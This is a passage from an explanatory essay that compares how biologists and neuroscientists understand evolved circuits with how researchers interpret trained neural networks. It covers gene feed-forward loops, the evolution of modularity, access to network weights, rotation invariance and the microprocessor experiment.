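If half of the Y protein disappears every 30 minutes, a is about 0.023 per minute. The delay is then 30 minutes when the threshold is half the steady level (K/Y = 0.5) and about 10 minutes when it is a fifth (K/Y = 0.2). If the threshold is half and the signal lasts only 10 minutes, Y reaches about 21% of its steady level and the cell never starts making Z. When a long signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops immediately, even though plenty of Y remains. The loop therefore responds only to persistent signals and shuts down without delay.

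A plain chain, in which X activates Y and only Y activates Z, would ignore brief signals equally well. But after the signal ended, it would keep making Z until Y fell to the threshold, which takes (1/a) ln(Y/K), or 30 minutes in the first case and about 70 in the second. The direct arrow from X to Z removes that lag. Someone who knows the loop can therefore say what each of its three arrows contributes.

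Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the prediction on the genes *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. In this system, X is a protein that the small molecule cAMP activates, and Y is a protein that responds to arabinose. The researchers added or removed cAMP in a single step and tracked the genes' activity with a fluorescent protein. For comparison, they used the lactose genes, which X also controls but without such a loop. The arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes after cAMP was added, but showed no delay after it was removed. The 20-minute delay is about as long as the stray pulses of cAMP that occur naturally in the bacterium.

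In an incoherent loop, X activates Z but also activates a repressor of Z. Z rises fast until the repressor builds up, so it should reach its final level sooner. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues found this effect in the genes for digesting galactose, which responded about three times as fast as the lactose genes (*The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, 2006). When a mutation stopped the repressor from attaching to the galactose genes, the speed advantage disappeared. These experiments are good evidence that biologists can understand an evolved circuit well enough to predict its behavior, at least when it has only three parts and they already know the wiring.

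### When selection produces separate parts

A large network is easier to understand if it can be divided into modules, groups of parts that have many connections to each other, few to the rest of the network, and a job of their own. Living things often have modules. In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), Wentworth mentions that biologists can fuse a piece of one protein to another without destroying its function, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. Simulated evolution, by contrast, usually produces systems without clear modules, as the walking networks of Beer and his colleagues might suggest.

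In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed that the difference arises because demands in nature keep changing, while a typical simulation rewards the same task throughout. In one of their tasks, a network had to detect whether certain patterns, called objects, appeared on the left and right halves of an artificial retina of eight pixels, and then combine the two answers. When the required combination stayed the same, the evolved networks weren't modular. When it kept switching, for example between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side", the networks developed a module for each half. In their experiments on logic circuits, they changed the goal every 20 generations, and evolution reached a given level of performance much faster than with a fixed goal. The goals had to share the same sub-tasks, since switching between unrelated goals didn't help.

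This theory also predicts where modules should be missing. Wentworth's example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins. Its task has hardly changed, and most of its many pieces have no obvious function of their own. Evidence from whole organisms is more doubtful. Alon and two colleagues reported in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) that bacteria from changeable environments had more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questioned the link.

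Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. They argued that connections use up an animal's resources, because it has to grow nerve fibres, maintain them and send signals along them. They evolved networks of at most 23 neurons on the retina task, where the goal was always to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In half of the experiment, selection rewarded only correct answers to the 256 possible images. In the other half, it also favoured networks with a lower total connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. To keep performance more important, they took this cost into account only a quarter of the time. Each half had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with 1,000 networks.

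The researchers measured modularity with a score, Q, which compares the number of connections inside a network's modules with the number expected by chance. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fell into separate modules in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. The median network that evolved with the cost classified every image correctly, while the median network that evolved without it got 98% right. When the researchers changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the others.

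Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and they found perfect networks throughout the range. Tangled networks could therefore score as well as neat ones, as the previous section argued, so selection for correct answers alone did not favor modularity. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so selecting for low connection cost as well led evolution to them. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that the same kind of cost also arranges modules in a hierarchy, with larger ones made up of smaller ones.

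Clune and colleagues say that modular networks are easier to understand. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether people could explain them faster. Penalizing connections doesn't guarantee a neat division either, since the left and right pixels were not in separate modules in 44% of the runs with the penalty.

### Why a neuron might stand for one thing

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that single neurons are also readable because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy.

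An example shows how these two facts combine. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, u and v, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If one neuron follows u and the other follows v, each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative, so each fires at an average rate of 1, for a total of 2. The neurons could carry the same information if one followed (u + v)/√2 and the other (u − v)/√2. But each mixture can fall as low as −1.41, so each neuron would need a baseline of 1.41, and the total average rate would rise to 2.83. A brain that has to save energy will therefore tend to give each quantity its own neuron.

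If activity could fall below zero, neither scheme would need a baseline, and the average sum of squared activities would be the same for both. So energy limits alone may not favour readable neurons. Which scheme uses less energy also depends on which combinations of u and v occur. If u and v are never extreme together, so that their sizes never add up to more than 1, the mixtures only fall to −0.71. The mixed scheme then needs a total baseline of 1.41, compared with 2 for the separate scheme, so it uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell similarly say that neurons specialise only if the distribution of inputs is "square" enough, meaning that its corners are filled.

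They add that the responses of single neurons can reveal which method a network uses. Their example is a small artificial network that sorts four points into two classes. It can use a difficult rule that combines two coordinates, or it can read the answer directly from a third coordinate, along which a gap separates the classes. If the gap is large, the network learns the direct method and represents the points with two neurons. If the gap is small, it learns the difficult rule and uses four neurons, one for each point.

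Whittington and Dorrell draw mainly on brain regions involved in navigation, memory and planning, and they admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where nobody knows the underlying method. Artificial networks also complicate the thesis. Many of them cut off their neurons' output at zero, which researchers have found makes responses more modular, yet most neurons in trained networks are still polysemantic. That may be because ordinary training doesn't penalize activity. If the cause is superposition, though, penalizing activity could not give every concept its own neuron.

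### Wentworth's argument from biology to AI

Wentworth once believed nobody should expect to find intelligible structure in organisms or in deep neural networks. In *Book Review* he describes a synthetic biologist who showed an engineer a circuit that had evolved on a computer. The engineer refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". Wentworth says Alon's book was a major reason he changed his mind.

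Part of Wentworth's case is statistical. The book analyses an *E. coli* network with 519 connections. In it, 40 transcription factors regulate their own genes, compared with about one in a random network, and there are 42 feed-forward loops, compared with about two. Wentworth concludes that the wiring is far from random.

His other point is that a circuit has to work in spite of noise, and very few designs do. For example, a cell may happen to have 20% more receptors than usual, and a simple detector would then report a signal 20% too strong. Some cells use receptors that both activate a messenger molecule and deactivate it, which looks like wasted effort. Let there be N receptors, each of which activates inactive messengers at a rate c and deactivates active ones at a rate d, where the rates depend on whether the receptor has caught a signal. The level of active messenger settles when

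N × c × (inactive messenger) = N × d × (active messenger),

so the ratio of active to inactive messenger is c/d. N cancels, and the number of receptors no longer affects the reading. Wentworth also reports a computer search for chemical systems that could reliably lay out the body of an embryo. Only a few tiny regions of the possible settings worked, and they all used a similar mechanism. If function restricts evolution to a few designs, investigators who know the function have only a few designs to consider.

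The statistical point is weak evidence of readability. The signs of Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, also recur in patterns far from random, and nobody can read it. The argument about noise is stronger, because it explains what the odd features are for. However, a textbook contains the mechanisms biologists have managed to explain, so we can't use it to judge how many others will resist explanation. Defenders can reply that every science has unsolved problems, and that an unexplained mechanism may still be explainable.

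This argument is harder to apply to AI, because a trained network has almost none of the noise that restricts the cell's options. Cells contain varying numbers of receptors, but a computer multiplies the same weights each time and gets practically the same result. Networks must still handle varied inputs, and developers sometimes add noise during training by switching off random neurons. It is an open question whether these demands leave as few workable designs as a cell's chemistry does, and Wentworth's review doesn't settle it.

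### Small circuits in a large network

The whole *E. coli* diagram has hundreds of parts, compared with three in a feed-forward loop. More than 70% of the operons connect to the dense overlapping regulons, which Shen-Orr and colleagues suggest may be the core of the network's computation. As they acknowledge, biologists can't work out what such a group computes without the rule by which each operon combines its inputs. The parts that biologists can explain arrow by arrow often lie at the outputs of this denser layer.

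A wiring diagram is not enough to predict how a gene circuit behaves, even when the circuit has only three parts. The feed-forward loop that controls the genes for *E. coli*'s flagella, the whip-like tails it swims with, works roughly by OR logic, where either X or Y is enough to turn the genes on. It starts without delay and keeps running for about an hour after the signal stops, the opposite of the arabinose circuit. When researchers deleted the gene for Y, the extra hour disappeared. *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* makes the general claim in its title, and in its simulations two motif circuits responded very differently to the same series of inputs. These results weaken the idea of a fixed parts list, but a biologist who measures the logic and thresholds can still predict what each circuit will do.

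Other critics doubt that motifs are special. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports in *If our genes are wired like circuits* that some scientists suggested feed-forward loops only seemed abundant because knowledge of how genes influence one another was incomplete. A Dutch group proposed that the loops could arise as a side effect of the way genomes evolve, without selection for what they do. If the group is right, a biologist can't infer from a loop's abundance that it has a purpose. The loop's behaviour would still follow from its wiring and thresholds, so the measurements on the arabinose genes would stand.

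### The same trait from different wiring

Species can keep a trait while the genes and connections behind it change. John True and Eric Haag named this developmental system drift in 2001. For example, baker's yeast and *Candida albicans*, which infects humans, both have two mating types, **a** and α, and in both species certain genes must be on in **a** cells and off in α cells. In *Candida*, an activator present only in **a** cells switches them on. In baker's yeast they are on by default, and a repressor present only in α cells switches them off. A biologist who knew one species and assumed the other worked the same way would wrongly predict the effect of deleting the activator or the repressor.

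Drift is a problem for the claim that function leaves evolution few choices. The genes do the same things in both yeasts, but different proteins bring this about. The degeneracy of nerve circuits is a similar kind of freedom. If trained networks drift too, two models with equal scores may differ inside, and a researcher who has explained one will have to check the explanation again in the other. But drift doesn't make either system unreadable. Each yeast's arrangement takes one sentence to describe. Drift does make it harder to transfer understanding from one system to another, which would matter most if developers kept replacing their models faster than researchers could study them.

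### Costs that ordinary training lacks

The experiments on modules only partly support optimism about understanding trained networks. Selection for performance alone produced tangled structure, and readable structure needed some further pressure, such as a penalty on connections or changing goals. Ordinary training usually includes neither. Setting a weight to zero saves no memory, and the loss function measures only errors.

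Many developers add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors spreading a signal over several connections, whereas a fixed penalty for each connection would favor removing connections. Suppose a neuron needs to receive a signal at strength 1. A single connection of weight 1 adds a penalty of 1. Two connections of weight ½, from two neurons that carry the same signal, deliver the same total but add only ¼ + ¼ = ½.

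A language model may nevertheless face some pressure towards modules, because one set of weights has to handle translation, arithmetic, poetry and much else. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner found that simulated gene networks became modular when they had to acquire new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones. Their proposal does not require a constantly changing goal, because a single genome must produce different patterns in different conditions, much as a language model must. But such results depend on the details of the simulation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulates hosts and parasites. The goals changed there too, but modularity did not increase with any combination of settings.

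Developers choose the loss function, so they can add any penalty they like. Some now train networks in which nearly all the weights are zero, hoping the remaining connections will be easier for people to follow.

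## The case that access to the weights changes the problem

Alon's group assembled its wiring diagram of *E. coli* from many published experiments, but the diagram did not show how strongly each regulator acted. Someone who studies a trained network has the whole diagram and the strength of every connection from the start. Chris Olah listed the differences between the two fields in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He says he knows little neuroscience, but he was struck by how much easier his own job was and urged colleagues to exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". Better instruments have since helped biologists narrow some of the gaps more than others.

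### Reading activity and wiring

A network computes its answer in steps, and a program can save every intermediate number, so researchers can record all the neurons at once on any input. Olah says researchers often use recordings of how each neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs.

Biologists come closest to this with larval zebrafish, which are small and nearly transparent. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings of over 70,000 neurons from across the brain of a single larva. These recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but changes too slowly to show events that last milliseconds. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements of voltage, taken about 200 times a second. The researchers obtained usable traces from 12,935 to 19,039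 neurons per fish, at most about a quarter of the brain's neurons. The eyes cast shadows on some of the rest, and the researchers had to discard many neurons because blood flow created moving stripes in the images.

Recordings cover a much smaller share of the neurons in mammals. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice and cleanly separated the signals of 75,708 neurons, an average of 108 per probe. A single mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCAM*, image more than 9,000 neurons at once in freely moving mice, but only in the upper part of the cortex. Because each recording session covers only some brain regions, *Inpainting the Neural Picture* presents a method for inferring activity in the unrecorded regions from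 recordings of other animals.

Neuroscientists work hard to obtain a connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, but Olah points out that it would not show how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. A network's weights show both. The zebrafish project may narrow this gap, because its researchers are also mapping the synapses of the fish whose activity they recorded. This will let them compare wiring and activity in one brain, though they will still have to infer the connection strengths.

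Olah has also explained why reading the weights might succeed where testing inputs cannot. A network that classifies pictures of 100 pixels, each black or white, has about 10^30 possible inputs, too many to test. If it has one middle layer of 50 neurons and a single output, it has only 5,050 connections, and their weights (plus a fixed offset for each neuron) determine its answer to every picture. Programmers similarly work out what a program does by reading its code instead of trying every input. The weights and offsets describe the network completely, but that description may still be very hard to use, as the results on planted backdoors show.

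Another advantage is that many networks reuse their weights. An image network usually applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a neuron that detects an edge in the top left corner has exact copies everywhere else, and researchers need to understand only one of them. Olah counts about 1,000 different neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but the largest still have millions of different neurons. No instrument could give biologists this advantage. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compares shared weights to repeated body segments, but each segment has its own cells, and a biologist cannot assume that they match.

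### Changing inputs and parts

A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting the whole head, an ear, fur, or something that merely tends to appear near dogs. Researchers can investigate by building an image that excites the neuron. They begin with random noise and calculate, for every pixel x, how the neuron's activity a would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then they adjust all the pixels:

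new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η again sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, applied to the input while the weights stay fixed. After many steps the image may show a complete dog's head or only an eye, and whatever appears is there because it made the neuron more active. Olah attaches a caveat, since researchers usually add rules that keep the image from looking like static, and those rules also affect the result. The method suits images better than text, because a word cannot change by a small amount.

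Nobody can calculate ∂a/∂x, the gradient of activation with respect to the input, for a living neuron. Neuroscientists instead train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, optimise an image to excite this model, and show the image to the animal. The neuron's response can confirm that the image excites it. Olah questions whether everything in the image matters to the real neuron, since some of it may excite only the model.

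Researchers can intervene exactly on a network, setting any neuron to any value or changing a single weight. Olah cites two models that researchers edited: an image generator that stopped drawing trees after they ablated certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that could no longer see one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced their version into the original. The nearest biological tool is optogenetics, in which neuroscientists genetically alter chosen neurons so that light can activate or silence them. It is a powerful method for establishing causes, but it does not let anyone set the strength of each connection.

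Exact interventions can still give puzzling results. Meshulam and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes silenced a brain region that seemed to be involved in a decision and seen little change in behaviour, which suggests that other regions contribute. A trained network can also contain backup mechanisms, so if ablating a neuron changes nothing, the researcher still has to find out whether the neuron was idle or another part of the network took over its function.

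### Returning to the same network

Neuroscientists who report an interesting neuron soon lose it, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change. A trained network is a file, so researchers at different institutions can study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector. Understanding one neuron helps them understand its neighbours, and Olah describes thousands of such starting points. He adds that no animal suffers in this work, though he wonders whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

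The 12 laboratories that made the mouse recordings came as close to this as they could by training their mice on one standard task, aiming a probe at the same brain location in every animal, and publishing the data. Other scientists can reanalyse the recordings but cannot run new experiments on the same mice. Outsiders can face a similar obstacle with AI, because many companies do not release the weights of their best models.

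Olah mentions the absence of recording noise only in passing, but it greatly reduces the number of trials an experiment needs. Suppose that silencing a neuron changes an animal's response by half as much as the response normally varies from trial to trial. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 32 trials with the neuron silenced and 32 without. The animal also changes during the experiment. The mice in the 12-laboratory study, for example, became slower and less accurate towards the end of their sessions, which averaged 645 trials. In a network, one run with the neuron and one without are enough to measure the effect on that input, since practically nothing else differs. Chatbots give varied replies only because their programs choose words partly at random, and researchers can switch that off or repeat the same random choices.

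Olah's list leaves out saved copies from training. Researchers can use these copies to trace how a neuron developed, but they can also experiment on them. They can study a copy from the day before some ability appeared as freely as the finished network, and resume training from it with one thing changed. Biologists can do something similar with the evolution of microbes, though not with a mouse's brain. Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of *E. coli* in 1988, and his team froze samples every 500 generations so that biologists can revive an ancestor and let it evolve again.

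The list also omits retraining under altered conditions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used this method in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The layers of a language model pass along a list of numbers, and in large models a few places in that list hold values up to 20 times larger than the rest. One possible cause was the step that rescales the list between layers. The researchers altered that step, trained the model again and found outliers at least as strong as before, so that step was not the cause. The closest equivalent in biology is raising animals in unusual conditions. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens and later found few cells in the visual cortex that responded to it. But two kittens differ in many ways, whereas two training runs can share their starting weights and data. The main limit on retraining networks is cost.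 The model that Elhage and colleagues retrained had 200 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as some of the largest.

In 2026 Olah made this case to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account by a neuroscientist in the audience, agrees that language models are easier to study than brains, partly because researchers can freeze and reset the weights. But the neuroscientist thinks the talk was poorly received because many people there wanted to understand brains and animals, and Olah was offering them a different subject.

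### What crude access to brains has achieved

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues from the fact that neuroscientists found reward sites in brains without any of these advantages. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current was rewarding, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Pope compares their position to that of investigators studying a set of AIs handed over by aliens. Each AI is unique and always running, and nobody can pause or copy it. The investigators may insert at most ten electrodes into each AI, all much larger than the circuits they are meant to measure, and must use the technology of the 1960s. Few people would expect them to find the AIs' reward signal.

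Pope thinks progress on decoding networks has been disappointing compared with progress on brains, although researchers' far better access to networks might be expected to make them easier to decode. He infers that brains may be more readable than present networks of the same size, perhaps because they have sparser connections and must save energy. He also allows that neuroscience has had more researchers and that its published successes may look better than they are. Since evolution produced readable brains by accident, he concludes that developers who aim for readable networks should be able to do better.

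Olds and Milner found out where to apply a current, which is much less than explaining how a rat's brain computes reward. Researchers have done comparable things to networks quickly. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quotes a group that studied an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. In the first network they looked at, they tried the simplest method they could think of and found a pattern of activity they could use to remove most of the agent's cheese-seeking. They could also send the agent to other places by adjusting activity, though one of them estimated that this worked for about half the locations in many mazes. Partial control therefore seems easier to get in a network than in a brain, as the argument from access predicts, but neither case shows whether a full explanation is possible.

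### Whether another design would be easier to inspect

1a3orn argues that the tables of weights inside a network may be the most readable form in which anyone can build a mind. Every generally intelligent system known so far consists of many simple connected units, including the brains of species that evolved intelligence separately, and engineers who tried other routes to general intelligence failed. Among these systems, 1a3orn considers networks that compute in step, one layer after another, the easiest to inspect. Brain cells fire at their own times, so an investigator has to follow the timing of signals as well as their strength. A machine that stored its connection strengths in physical components would be even harder to inspect, because reading a single strength might take enormous effort.

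In the post, 1a3orn attributes the remaining difficulty to what networks learn. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, and 1a3orn expects that it would be just as hard to interpret at first. Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons supports this. But Beer's evolved agent only had to tell circles from diamonds, and explaining its 14 neurons still took 35 pages, so what a network learns cannot be the whole cause. The claim about alternatives also covers only designs that people already know will work. Neither evolution nor most AI developers have searched for readable designs, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that none exists. 1a3orn does not claim that present networks are as readable as possible.

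A reader who had spent years studying the brain raised a different objection in the discussion of the post, arguing that functions are much more firmly fixed in place in a brain than in a network. The substantia nigra in the midbrain, for example, sits in the same place and does much the same job in different people and even different species, and experience can alter the brain's connections only locally. Another reader added that in a network a function may turn up anywhere, in several copies or spread across layers, and that retraining can move it.

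1a3orn replied that the cleverest animals have the most cortex, and that cortex is flexible. The neuroscientist thought people overrate that flexibility, since a nerve cell's long fibre takes its route before birth and can shift its end only slightly afterwards. Someone else pointed out that a network's wiring does not change during training either, and that changing the connection strengths alone can produce very different functions.

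The objection is right that an atlas of one brain helps a surgeon with the next patient, while an atlas of one network may not fit another. But Olah reports in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* that parts of networks do specialise, and that the same features and circuits form repeatedly in separately trained models, which weakens the objection somewhat. The objection also matters less within a single network, because every copy is identical and a function stays where researchers found it until someone changes the weights.

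### Visible numbers, hidden coordinates

A more basic limit applies even when a function has been found to be simple and researchers have every weight. Suppose a small network receives two numbers, the first for whether a word is plural and the second for whether it is a name. A table of weights W1 turns these into the states of two middle neurons, and a second table W2 turns those states into two outputs. In the simplest version, both tables are the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One middle neuron then stands for "plural" and the other for "name", and anyone can read this off the weights.

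Now let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Its transpose Rᵀ, with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), turns everything back again. Replace W1 by R·W1 and W2 by W2·Rᵀ. The two rotations cancel, so

(W2·Rᵀ)(R·W1) = W2·W1,

and the network gives the same output for every input. But all eight weights are now 0.71 or −0.71. A plural word that is not a name sets the middle neurons to (0.71, 0.71), and a name that is not plural sets them to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, and the second gives the same reading in either case. Every number is still visible and exact, but the concepts lie along diagonals that no single neuron marks.

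Any other angle would work equally well. With two neurons there is one angle to choose, and with d neurons there are d(d − 1)/2. The layers of Elhage and colleagues' model passed along a list of 1,280 numbers, which gives 818,560 angles.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on that model by multiplying a random rotation, or its transpose, into every table of weights that read from the list or wrote to it. The model's average error barely changed from its original 3.02, and starting the training from different random weights changed it far more. The rescaling step between layers does not interfere, because a rotation does not change the overall size of the list. *QuaRot* (2024) and *SpectrumQuant* (2026) use such rotations to help compress language models, and the rotations themselves do not change the output.

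The rotation trick fails when neurons have a cut-off, such as replacing negative values with zero. If the two middle neurons did this, the state (−0.71, 0.71) would become (0, 0.71), and the rotated network would output (0.5, 0.5) where the original gave (0, 1). A cut-off therefore favors lining concepts up with individual neurons. Olah thinks this often happens, though many neurons stay polysemantic.

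Training does not treat all coordinates alike, even in the list between layers. Otherwise the outliers would not appear in particular places. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that should be about 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary and higher if some hold extreme values. It was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same numbers. They also trained models with rotations built in between the layers, and these performed as well as the original. This made rounding errors an unlikely cause and left Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, as the leading candidate. So the original coordinates reflect something about how training works, but this does not show what the outliers represent.

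Olah's comparison with compiled programs also applies to weights. A line such as y = x + 5 means little until the reader knows what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activity affects another, and makes sense only to someone who knows what both activities represent. Olah argues that if researchers found the right coordinates, they could read each weight separately, as a link between two concepts they already understood.

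## Whether full access is enough: the microprocessor experiment

Someone who has every number in a network can still choose a bad way to analyse them. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) blamed the methods of molecular biology for much of the confusion in his own field. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and he felt that they understood it less as the facts piled up. To try out the biologists' approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined them mending an old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

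The biologists in the story know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and see which damage stops the music. One researcher finds that the radio needs a long, extendable object and calls it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that some radios need a graphite object instead, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that sets which object the radio uses. Both objects are evidently aerials, but nobody in the story learns what an aerial does.

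The catalogue of parts helps with some repairs. If a part is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, the biologists can replace it. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because the fault would not show in the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix it because engineers share a formal language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each part as well as the connections, so a trained reader can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Biologists drew arrows between proteins and seldom put numbers on them. Alon's equations for the feed-forward loop are the kind of description Lazebnik wanted, and they predicted a delay that experimenters could check.

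The essay is a parody, and Lazebnik admits in a caption that the radio is still broken, partly because its circuit diagram went missing. But his argument against colleagues who thought cells were too complex for engineers' methods is serious. He argues that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

### A chip in place of an animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording turned the joke into an experiment. They wanted a system that was more complex than a radio but that people still understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari games console.

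The Visual6502 team had already worked out the chip's wiring by removing the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope, and tracing the circuits in the images, partly with software and partly by eye. This gave them a complete list of the connections among the chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. They also wrote a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal.

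Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the circular problem that led to the microprocessor experiment. Neuroscientists can't tell whether a method will work until they have the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful until they can test the method. The chip provided both the data and a known answer to test methods against.

The correct explanation of the chip is the one that electrical engineering students learn. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and repeats. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores of one byte each. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether each method would lead an investigator towards this hierarchy. This is a stricter test than prediction,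 because the simulator already predicts everything the chip does.

### Seven methods and what they found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's list of connections, which is its connectome. They had developed an algorithm to sort nerve cells into types by their connections, and they ran it on the region that contains three of the registers. One group it found contained transistors that store a value from one tick of the clock to the next. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are used, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and someone who knew the groups would still not know that the chip follows instructions.

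Next they ablated every transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay switched on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

A transistor serves any program that uses the operation it belongs to, so a neuroscientist who called some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Suppose that only Donkey Kong subtracts while it starts up. Lesioning a transistor that matters only for subtraction would then stop that game alone, but the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong once the experimenter added another game that subtracts. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are just as easy to misread, because they could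 include some that only ever need to be on during start-up and some that belong to an instruction none of the games had reached.

Neuroscientists also describe a nerve cell by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording counted each change from off to on as a firing, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors' firing rates followed brightness closely, and some clearly peaked at one level. The paper shows five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting the screen's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect the correlation arises because the game passes through stages that differ in both what the chip is doing and what the screen shows.

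To study joint activity, they picked 64 transistors and recorded the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the group as a whole behaved nothing like 64 independent switches. The combination sounds odd, but small correlations add up. Suppose that each transistor fires in 5% of time steps. If they are independent, the number that fire together has a variance of 64 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.05, the variance becomes

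3.04 × (1 + 63 × 0.05) ≈ 12.6,

about four times as large, because there are 2,016 pairs. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of nerve cells and hoped to learn from it how the cells interact. A chip whose parts interact in a very simple way produces it too, so it reveals little about the interactions.

Brain scanners and many electrodes record the average activity of a region rather than of single cells. Jonas and Kording imitated them by averaging the switching over patches of the chip, and got signals that looked much like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms. Signal strength also fell with frequency along roughly the curve that neuroscientists often take as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system settles by itself on the border between order and disorder. But the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, and Jonas and Kording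 find it very hard to attribute criticality to a processor.

Granger causality is a way to infer which regions influence which. It compares two forecasts of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₙYₜ₋ₙ + error

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₙYₜ₋ₙ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₙXₜ₋ₙ + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past clearly improves a forecast of Y. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps and controlled for the other regions. The method correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the chip's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers. Researchers applying the method to a brain would have no circuit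 diagram to check the results against.

Dimensionality reduction was the only one of these analyses to use the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. It looks for a few patterns that, mixed in different proportions, approximately reproduce the recording. Jonas and Kording put the activity over 100,000 time steps into a table X, which has 351 million entries, and searched for two smaller tables, W and H, that have no negative entries and whose product W·H is close to X. They used six patterns, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, so W and H together have about 621,000 entries. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern matched the chip's clock, one matched the opposite phase of the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading from and writing to memory.

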